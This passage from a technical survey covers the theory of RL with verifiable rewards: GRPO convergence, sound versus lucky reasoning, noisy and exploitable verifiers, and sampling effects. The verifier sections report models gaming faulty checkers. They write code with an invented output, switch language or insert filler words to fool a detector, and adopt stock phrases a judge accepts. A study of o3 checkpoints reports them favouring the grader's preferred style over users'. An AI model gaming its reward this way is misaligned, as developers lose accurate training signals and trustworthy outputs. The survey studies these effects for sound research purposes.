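*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharper result about the need for easy examples. The task gives the links of two separate chains, in any order, and a starting point, and asks for the end of the chain containing that point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can always answer in one step, but a one-layer transformer can follow the chain link by link. If enough training problems start near the end, policy gradient on a one-layer linear transformer learns to do this in polynomial time, and the learned method also works from starting points further from the end than any in training. Without such problems, the model's responses remain essentially unchanged even after exponentially many training steps.

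The model learns the direct route even though the reward does not require it, and a model that wanders back and forth can also reach the right end almost every time. One intuition is that a longer walk has more chances for a mistake. If each step has a 5% chance of crossing to the other chain, a five-step walk stays on its own chain 77% of the time, and a 50-step walk only 8% of the time. Direct walks are therefore more common among correct responses than among incorrect ones.

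In other problems the obstacle is one unlikely step. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk among clusters of ideas. Easy steps stay within a cluster, and rare ones, such as applying the right theorem, lead to another. If each step has a 0.001 chance of leaving, the walk spends 1,000 steps in a cluster on average. The paper proves that search which rewards the rare steps shortens this time, and that policy gradient can train the model to favour those steps. Because the reward goes to the rare steps, the result does not show that the model would find them if trained with a final-answer reward.

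### Sound reasoning and lucky answers

The models so far specify in advance which steps are right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument that only divides responses into those with sound reasoning and those with unsound reasoning. Let $s$ be the probability of sound reasoning, and $a$ and $b$ the probabilities of a correct answer after sound and unsound reasoning, respectively. The paper's premise, called the Logic Prior, is that $a>b$.

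The mean reward on the prompt is $sa+(1-s)b$. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the average GRPO advantage in a large group:

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma},\qquad\text{unsound: }-\frac{s(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

With $s=0.2$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, these are 1.46 and −0.36. Wen and colleagues conclude that every update makes sound reasoning more likely.

The advantages are right, but the conclusion does not follow for every policy. Suppose a model has 100 sound solutions, each with probability 0.005, and all of them give the correct answer. It also has one flawed solution with probability 0.4 that reaches the correct answer, and 100 flawed solutions with probability 0.001 each that fail. Then $a=1$ and $b=0.8$, so the premise holds. But an earlier section showed that under the plain gradient, a tabular policy widens the lead of its most probable correct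 response, which here is the flawed one. The probability of sound reasoning starts at 0.5, falls immediately and eventually goes to zero, and dividing by $\sigma$ changes only how fast this happens.

Natural policy gradient removes this effect, and the share of sound reasoning then grows at the rate $s(1-s)(a-b)$. It stops growing at 56%, which was sound reasoning's share of the correct responses at the start, because $b$ rises to 1 as the failing solutions disappear and the reward no longer distinguishes sound reasoning from luck.

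A shortcut causes trouble earlier in the response. Suppose a problem asks for the hundredth term of a sequence. The model can derive a formula in ten steps, each right with probability 0.9, or it can guess the pattern from the first few terms, which gives the right answer half the time. If any error makes the answer wrong, a derivation succeeds only 35% of the time. Wen and colleagues would class derivations with an error as unsound. If the model derives 40% of the time, then $a=1$ and $b=0.35$, so the premise holds by a wide margin.

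But the model has to choose between deriving and guessing before the derivation has succeeded or failed. For that choice, the task-advantage ratio of deriving is $0.35/0.5=0.7$, so training makes derivations rarer. Deriving becomes the better choice only if the accuracy of each step rises above 0.933, and training has to raise it that far before the model guesses almost every time. A simpler remedy is to choose different problems. On problems where the obvious pattern is right only 5% of the time, the ratio is 7.

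To measure soundness, Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each solution for errors three times. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. There was also no clear gap at large $k$ on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before RLVR.

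The stricter measure depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked many of its verdicts by hand, but they acknowledge that the model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no error. They avoided that problem in another experiment by fine-tuning the same base model on solutions from successive stages of training and testing the resulting models on AIME. Later solutions produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions, though this does not establish that the solutions were sound.

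Their own training run fits the example of the lucky solution. After 400 steps, nearly all answers were correct on the training questions that the model had fully learned, but the median share of those correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. When every answer in a group is correct, every response earns the same reward, so GRPO provides no further training signal, even though the checker judged every answer correctly.

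### What full reasoning traces would add

Supervised learning shows how much information a final answer leaves out. In the standard theoretical model, an unknown next-token rule from a known class generates a trace of $T$ tokens for each prompt, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees $n$ prompts with their full traces and must reproduce every token of the trace on new prompts.

Longer traces might be expected to need more examples, since they offer more chances to fail. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proves that they do not. For binary tokens, the number of traces needed for a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is of order

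$$\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $D$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every combination of outputs. For larger vocabularies a related dimension replaces $D$. With $D=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 10,000 traces are enough, apart from constants, whether each has ten tokens or ten thousand. No learner can improve on this in general, because learning to predict a single token already takes as many examples.

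Li's learner is impractical, but Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate for binary tokens with a simple learner. It draws random samples from the training traces, fits a rule to each sample that reproduces those traces exactly, and chooses each token by majority vote of the rules. On most new prompts, the majority is right at every step, even though different rules fail at different steps. A single rule can need more data by a factor of $\log T$ for traces of length $T$. The number of rules in the vote grows only logarithmically with trace length, from 15 for 100-token traces to 21 for 10,000-token traces at $\delta=0.01$.

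*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) compares how many examples a learner needs when it sees full traces and when it sees only their final tokens. In its model, a rule gives probabilities for the next binary token, as a language model does, and the learner has to predict the probability of the final one. For one natural class, the next token's probability is a logistic function of the last $d$ tokens. With traces of $d^2$ tokens and an error of $\varepsilon$, full traces require at most about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, while final tokens alone require about $d^2/\varepsilon$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 10,000 examples against a million, ignoring logarithms and constants. For other classes the gap can be far wider, and it has no general bound when both learners have to reach the same error. If the learner with full traces has to reach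 an error smaller by a constant factor, final tokens require at most about $T/\varepsilon$ times as many examples, where $T$ is the trace length.

The computational loss is more serious. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the logistic class from full traces. If a standard conjecture about learning parities from noisy data is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from final tokens alone, even to a fixed accuracy and with traces no longer than $d$.

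A checker that compares answers with a reference gives the learner no information beyond the reference, so this barrier also applies to RLVR unless the base model already has useful knowledge. The parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues show that a little knowledge can be enough. Their theorem requires full traces in the pre-training data, but the fraction of examples with full traces can be as small as $d^{-k}$ for any fixed $k$.

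## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

The convergence theorems so far are about the share of answers that the verifier accepts. If the verifier is always right, that is also the share of correct answers. When the verifier makes mistakes, training can still bring the share of accepted answers to 1, but the share of correct answers may end up anywhere between 0 and 1.

Real checkers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that on the MATH-500 problems a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker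 rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

### Random errors

Suppose first that the chance of acceptance depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let TPR be the rate at which the checker accepts right answers and FPR the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On a prompt with success probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$a=\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p .$$

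The error rates do not depend on the model's parameters, so

$$\nabla a=D\,\nabla p,\qquad D=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}.$$

Statisticians call $D$ Youden's index. If the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, $D$ is 0.6, so the exact gradient keeps its direction but is 40% shorter. A model that always answers correctly would then get an average reward of only 0.8. The gradient vanishes if $D=0$ and points towards wrong answers if $D<0$.

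If the error rates are the same on every prompt and $D>0$, gradient ascent therefore follows the same path as with a perfect checker, only more slowly. If the rates differ between prompts, each prompt's gradient is scaled by its own factor. This changes the relative influence of prompts that share parameters, so gradient ascent can converge to a different limit.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) develop this theory for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and conclude that random errors with $D>0$ change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit-test results. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

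| TPR | FPR | $D$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

As predicted, the sign of $D$ determined the direction of change. Under the theory, a factor as small as $-0.1$ should produce slow change in either direction, but the collapse at that value was much faster. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because failing models write longer responses. The training software gives zero reward to any response that exceeds the token limit, which adds false negatives and lowers $D$ further.

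These runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on GSM8K with two smaller Qwen2.5 models and found that the accuracy gap persisted with much more compute. However, the extra compute went into more responses per prompt, which makes each gradient estimate less noisy but does not remove the factor $D$. The theory therefore also predicts a gap after the same number of steps. A direct test would need many more steps.

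### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed reward, which errors also affect. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $D/\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. The two-response equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{2D\,p^2(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}} .$$

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $D=0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. The factor of two is exact for the plain gradient, but GRPO's slowdown depends on $p$. With a perfect checker, GRPO speeds up learning on hard prompts by dividing by a small reward standard deviation. False positives keep the standard deviation large, so GRPO loses most of that speedup.

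| Time to reach $p=0.5$ | Perfect checker | TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, from 0.01 | 54 | 90 |
| GRPO, from 0.01 | 9.9 | 38 |
| Plain gradient, from 0.0001 | 5,009 | 8,350 |
| GRPO, from 0.0001 | 100 | 3,340 |

The equation also explains why the two runs with $D=0.3$ differed. At $p=0.128$, GRPO moves at 52% of its normal speed if all the errors are false negatives, but at 23% if they are all false positives. Above $p=0.5$, false negatives slow it more. Rad and colleagues relate the difference between the runs to their late-training rates, where the shortfall shrinks like $1/t^2$ without false negatives and like $1/t$ with them. But under those rates, the run with false positives should have done better, and it did worse. The early part of the curve is more relevant here because accuracies were below 21%.

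Verifier errors also increase the number of responses needed to estimate the gradient from samples. Near $p=0.5$ with symmetric errors, the reward's variance stays about the same while the expected gradient is multiplied by $D$. An equally accurate estimate therefore needs about $1/D^2$ times as many responses, which is 2.8 times as many at $D=0.6$ and 100 times as many at $D=0.1$. The problem is worse when correct responses are rare. If $p=0.001$ and the verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones, only about one accepted response in 250 is correct.

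False positives also produce updates on prompts that the model never solves. Under a perfect checker, these prompts contribute nothing. With an FPR of 0.2 and groups of 16, 97% of the groups from these prompts contain both reward values, and each moves the policy in a random direction. This may be why the effect of noise depends on how experimenters add it. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When every reward in a group of failures is flipped, the rewards are still uniform, so the group still contributes nothing.

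Shared parameters can help a model tolerate many incorrect rewards. In another study from the review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. A tabular policy would have learned wrong answers to all the inverted questions, but the trained model apparently applied what it learned from the correctly rewarded questions to the rest. This tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were inverted on only 30% of the questions.

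### Penalties and corrections

With a KL penalty, random errors change the limit as well as the speed. A correct response now has expected reward TPR and a wrong one FPR, so the reweighting formula gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{D}{\beta}.$$

Errors have the same effect as raising the coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/D$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $D=0.6$, a prompt with $p_0=0.1$ ends at 0.978 instead of 0.9996, and one with $p_0=10^{-6}$ ends at 0.0004 instead of 0.02. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise derives worse fixed points under a fixed penalty. In its experiments, which used a penalty and a fixed number of epochs, Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that drop may come from the training set-up, since restoring the clipping that these runs left out raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

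If the error rates are known, Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}},$$

whose average is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, acceptance is worth 1.33 and rejection −0.33. For the plain gradient with the same rates everywhere, this only subtracts a baseline and multiplies the learning rate by $1/D$, which also multiplies the noise. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction completely, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift and rescaling. The correction therefore has to come after normalisation.

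Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. A small language model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking some of the answers the rules rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real checkers, the forward correction scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than an uncorrected rule-based reward. It failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes.

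### Wrong answers that always pass

Suppose the checker accepts all correct responses and also always accepts certain wrong ones, whose total probability is $e$. The expected reward is then $a=p+e$, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of accepted response. The earlier convergence proofs still hold with $a$ in place of $p$, so the policy can reach full reward while still giving wrong responses.

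A base model might give 10% of its probability to correct responses that pass the verifier, 10% to wrong responses that pass, and 80% to responses that fail. Exact natural policy gradient preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses, so the model ends up answering correctly half the time. The training reward rises from 0.2 to 1, and accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

At the start of training, this checker accepts all the right answers and only 11% of the wrong ones, so $D=0.89$. If its errors were random, accuracy would approach 1. But training removes the wrong answers that the checker rejects and keeps those it accepts, so the false-positive rate among the wrong answers left at the end is 100%.

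Under the plain gradient, the result depends on how the initial probability is divided among the correct responses and among the wrong ones, because a tabular policy converges to the accepted response that was most likely at the start. With the same error rates, accuracy goes to 0 if the wrong 10% is a single response and the correct 10% is split evenly among ten, and it goes to 1 if the split is reversed.

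Systematic false negatives are less dangerous. If the checker rejects some correct responses but never accepts a wrong one, full reward still implies full accuracy. The model loses only the correct responses that the checker rejects. Training fails on a prompt only if the checker rejects every correct response the model can find.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with four responses per question. With the perfect checker, average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

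Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every answer, but even this only caused a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, nearly all responses passed by about step 50. Equal rewards give no gradient, so accuracy stopped rising. A checker that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, with accuracy levelling off at 64.3%. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

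To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average advantage that responses containing it would earn from a perfect checker. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than average. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a positive advantage spread along with correct answers and also led to a plateau, while rare triggers with a negative advantage died out.

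An update that preserved the relative probabilities of passing responses would not cause a collapse like the one with "python". Suppose 20% of responses are correct calculations, 10% contain code and are wrong but pass, and 70% are calculations that fail. This update would end with two thirds of the answers correct. But code, like the guessing shortcut in the last section, passes every time, while a calculation passes only 22% of the time. Training therefore favours code unless the model learns to calculate reliably first, which it does if code is rare enough at the start.

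Lowering the verifier's error rate did not always make the trained model more accurate. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted approximate answers on both sides of the correct value with one that accepted them on only one side, which halved the range. The one-sided verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training with it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. It presumably trained the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

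Another experiment used the perfect checker for some of the steps. Using it every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything and provided no gradient, so the training signal came only from the perfect checker.

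The triggers in these experiments are artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with natural checkers. In one run, a language model judge accepted generic opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Other false positives were harmless. Incomplete unit tests for a set of Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting held-out accuracy, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. According to the review, the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO. The tabular equations show why full reward does not guarantee accuracy, but they cannot predict which flaws a real model will exploit.

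### Random rewards that raise scores

A reward that ignores the response has $D=0$, so on average the model should learn nothing from it. Yet in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often did not show these gains. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

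Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which the exact-gradient theory leaves out. With $\epsilon=0.2$, clipping removes the gradient that raises a token's probability once that probability has risen by 20%, and the gradient that lowers it once it has fallen by 20%. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so only the lower limit affects a token that likely. Below that limit, random positive advantages still raise the token's probability, but random negative ones no longer lower it. On average, the updates therefore favour tokens that were already likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this could strengthen a tendency to reason in code, which is associated with correct answers.

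Contamination is a rival explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also tested random, inverted and deliberately wrong rewards, and found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by identifying layers in the model through which spurious training activates memorised answers.

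Neither explanation covers every result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that is not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. Gupta and Joshi cite work that finds the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal. That work also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model.

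*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same responses and random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates each, to separate the effect of the learner from that of response quality. The checkpoints still responded differently to the training, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The cause of the gains remains unsettled, but a higher benchmark score after RLVR does not prove that the reward carried any information about correctness.

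### Several strategies with the same reward

Even a perfect verifier does not always determine what the model learns, because different strategies may earn the same reward on every training prompt. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can train a model to use different strategies from its pre-training data on different problems. The range of problems a strategy works on can matter as much as how common it is at the start.

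A small extension of the tabular model shows this. Suppose there are $n$ equally frequent kinds of task. Each has its own special skill, which the model uses with probability 0.1, and a general strategy that works on all of them has probability 0.001. Both always earn full reward. The general strategy has one logit shared by all tasks, while each skill has its own. Under the plain gradient, these logits rise at the rates

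$$0.001\,(1-a)\quad\text{for the general strategy},\qquad \frac{0.1\,(1-a)}{n}\quad\text{for each skill}.$$

If the number of kinds of task, $n$, is above 100, the general strategy gains on the skills, and its lead keeps growing until it takes over. If $n$ is below 100, the skills take over instead, though the reward reaches 1 in both cases.

*Physics of RL* studies a related toy model in which the general strategy is reward-seeking, or reasoning about what will earn reward. The rarer this strategy is initially, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail over other strategies, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training, also predicts that more varied training at fixed compute favours strategies that work across environments.

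Reward alone is not enough to tell whether a model aims at the task or at the checker, because both aims lead to the same behaviour wherever the checker rewards what its designers intended. They lead to different behaviour where the checker makes mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) created a conflict between the two aims artificially, by training versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run on documents claiming that the grader preferred one coding style and the users or developers another. Later versions chose the grader's supposed style more often. The test covered only coding tasks and three neutral style choices, such as whether to write a loop or a list comprehension, so it does not establish how the same models would behave elsewhere.

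## Sampling noise, stale data and deep networks

Most of the convergence proofs so far assume exact gradients. A real training run estimates each gradient from a limited number of responses, which may come from a slightly older version of the model, and uses the estimate to update a deep network. Theorists have mostly studied these complications one at a time. Much of the theory still holds for tabular policies, but for deep networks the general theorems guarantee only that the gradient becomes small.

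### How a few draws can fix a bad policy

With exact gradients, natural policy gradient and gradient ascent with fixed-length steps converge much faster than plain gradient ascent. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that sampling reverses this ranking. The setting is a single prompt with finitely many responses, one of which is best, and rewards above 0 and at most 1. At each step the learner draws one response $y$ from the current policy. Natural policy gradient then raises that response's logit by $\eta\,r(y)/\pi(y)$ and leaves the others unchanged. The expected update equals the exact one because the policy draws $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$.

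Any positive reward makes a sampled response more likely, even when a better response exists. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.5 and start out equally likely, and $\eta=1$. If the first draw is the worse response, its probability rises to 0.73. It reaches 0.84 after a second such draw in a row and 0.966 after a fifth. The probability that the policy never samples the better response is $0.5\times0.73\times0.84\times\cdots\approx0.24$.

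The plain gradient avoids this trap because its steps shrink as the policy concentrates on one response. With the same rewards and learning rate, the better response still has a probability of about $1/t$ after $t$ consecutive draws of the worse one. The sum of these probabilities over $t$ is infinite, so the policy is certain to draw the better response eventually.

Mei and colleagues turn this into a general test. An algorithm's committal rate on a response $y$ is the largest $\alpha$ for which $1-\pi_t(y)$ shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\alpha}$ when every draw is $y$. The rate is 1 for the plain gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient and the normalised gradient. They prove that an algorithm with a rate above 1 on even one suboptimal response has a positive chance of never reaching the optimum.

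Under a mild further condition, an algorithm that commits to some worse response as fast as to the best one therefore cannot both be certain to reach the optimum and have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$. Running a fast algorithm several times and keeping the best result reduces the risk of failure. If a single run fails with probability 0.3, four independent runs all fail less than 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest that the risk of a single run failing explains why PPO, which they regard as a relative of natural policy gradient, gives such different results with different random seeds.

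### What a 0/1 reward changes

This kind of failure can occur only if a bad response receives a positive reward. With a 0/1 reward and no baseline, a wrong response produces no update, so sampling it repeatedly does not make it more likely.

Mei and colleagues show that natural policy gradient is certain to converge, and does so exponentially fast, if the learner subtracts a baseline between the best and second-best rewards. They call this an oracle baseline because a learner normally can't know those two rewards. But in RLVR, if a checker gives 1 to a single correct response and 0 to all others, any constant between 0 and 1 meets this condition.

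Sampling can still lock in a response that the checker wrongly accepts, since it earns the same reward as a correct one. It can also eliminate variety among correct responses. If a prompt has two possible responses, both correct and equally likely at the start, exact natural policy gradient keeps them equally likely. With one draw per step, no baseline and $\eta=1$, about 82% of runs only ever draw whichever response came first.

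Even with the plain gradient, an update on a correct response can lower the success probability. Suppose one correct response has probability 0.5, another has probability 0.01, and the rest is spread over very many wrong responses. With $\eta=1$, drawing the rare correct response lowers the success probability from 0.51 to 0.40. The update lowers every other response's logit in proportion to that response's probability, so the common correct response's logit falls far more than that of any wrong response. Averaged over all possible draws, one step still raises the success probability to 0.57.

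### Convergence with a constant learning rate

In textbook theory, noisy gradients require a learning rate that falls over time. With a constant rate $\eta$, the expected gain from a step is at least $\eta\|\nabla J\|^2$ minus a noise term proportional to $\eta^2$. Near the optimum the first term vanishes and the noise term remains, so the bound no longer guarantees improvement. A learning rate that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ restores the convergence guarantee but slows convergence.

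Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the textbook noise term is too large for softmax policies. As the policy concentrates on one response, both the curvature of $J$ and the variance of the gradient estimate shrink. In the two-response model, the squared length of a one-draw estimate averages $2p(1-p)^2$. As $p$ approaches 1, this vanishes as fast as the squared gradient, $2p^2(1-p)^2$. A small constant learning rate is therefore enough for the shortfall to shrink like $1/t$, as it does with exact gradients.

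The largest allowed learning rate depends on the problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) removes this restriction by proving that sampled softmax policy gradient converges to the best response with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The main step shows that the policy can't eventually draw only one response. If the policy draws a response only finitely often, the sum of that response's probabilities over the run is finite, so its logit moves only a finite distance. If the policy drew every response but one only finitely often, the remaining response's logit would also stay bounded, because its updates are proportional to the total probability of the others. With all logits bounded, every probability would stay above some positive constant, so the policy would keep drawing every response, which contradicts the assumption.

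Neither theorem strictly covers RLVR, because both assume that no two responses have the same expected reward. A 0/1 reward violates this assumption when there are three or more responses. The authors expect the results to hold without the assumption but have not proved that they do. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends convergence at any constant learning rate to policies with shared features, under conditions on those features. The average shortfall over $T$ steps eventually shrinks like $\log T/T$.

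For a 0/1 reward and shared parameters, there is the on-policy theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, and it shows how costly it is to guard against noise. A noisy step for one prompt can reduce success on another. They prove that the average success over the run falls below the base model's by at most about $\eta N/\gamma^2$, where $N$ is the response length and $\gamma$ the margin. To keep this loss below a tolerance $\delta$, they set $\eta$ to about $\gamma^2\delta/N$. With $N=20$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is $2.5\times10^{-7}$, or 100,000 times smaller than the constant rate they use when they control the sampling policy. The number of steps is then about

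$$\frac{N}{\gamma^4\delta^2\varepsilon}\,\max\!\Big(1,\frac{1-J_0}{\delta}\Big).$$

If the base model succeeds half the time and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this comes to $1.6\times10^{14}$ steps, compared with 200,000 for their best-of-$m$ algorithm. They expect a better analysis to lower the figure.

### Groups with no signal

GRPO learns by comparing the responses in a group, so a group with identical rewards teaches it nothing. All $G$ responses are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of an uninformative group is

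$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

At $p=0.01$ and $G=8$, this is $0.99^8$, or 92%. A batch of 512 such prompts contains only about 40 that contribute to the update.

| Success probability | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

*Chance that all responses in a group earn the same reward.*

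Larger groups do not reduce the number of responses needed to find a rare success. At $p=0.01$, a single success takes 100 responses on average, whatever the group size. Producing one informative group takes about 104 responses on average with groups of 8, and about 135 with groups of 64.

Prompts the model has solved provide no learning signal, just like those it always fails, so uninformative groups become more common as training succeeds. When Ge and colleagues trained a 7B model, prompts came to differ mainly in whether they were solved or still improving. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot exploit this difference, but their second algorithm, IS-GRPO, exploits it with a rule for selecting prompts.

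Group size also affects the noise in the rest of the batch. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate the covariance of the gradient estimate from $N$ prompts with $G$ responses each:

$$\frac{1}{NG}\,H+\frac{G-1}{NG}\,C.$$

Here $H$ is the covariance of an estimate from one response, and $C$ is the covariance between the estimates from two responses to the same prompt. For a fixed total of $NG$ responses, the noise grows with $G$, because responses to the same prompt share whatever is unusual about it. If the baseline didn't require several responses per prompt, it would be best to draw 512 responses from 512 different prompts. GRPO does require them, so choosing $G$ means trading the noise from shared prompts against the noise in the baseline.

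The best baseline is not the group mean. Without a KL penalty, Huang and colleagues find that the constant with the least variance for a prompt is

$$b=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\|^2\,r(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\|^2\big]},$$

an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with large scores. In the two-response model, this equals $1-p$, the value that removed all the variance in the example at the start of the report.

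They also derive a learning rate from the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the gradient divided by the variance of a one-response estimate. If $R$ is this ratio and $L$ bounds the curvature, the rate is

$$\eta=\frac1L\cdot\frac{NR}{1+NR}.$$

In the two-response model without a baseline, $R$ is the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$. With $N=64$, the rule gives a step size of $0.39/L$ at $p=0.01$ and $0.98/L$ at $p=0.5$. Noise is thus a reason to take shorter steps when success is rare, whereas the log-odds analysis favoured longer ones. In experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, the rule improved GRPO and two other methods.

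### Training on old responses

Many systems generate a large batch of responses and take several gradient steps before generating the next batch, so they copy new weights to the machines that generate text less often. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE with $S$ steps per batch and no correction for the age of the data.

Let $q$ be the policy that wrote the batch. With a tabular policy and unlimited samples, each step changes the logit of response $y$ by

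$$\eta\,\big[q(y)\,r(y)-J(q)\,\pi(y)\big].$$

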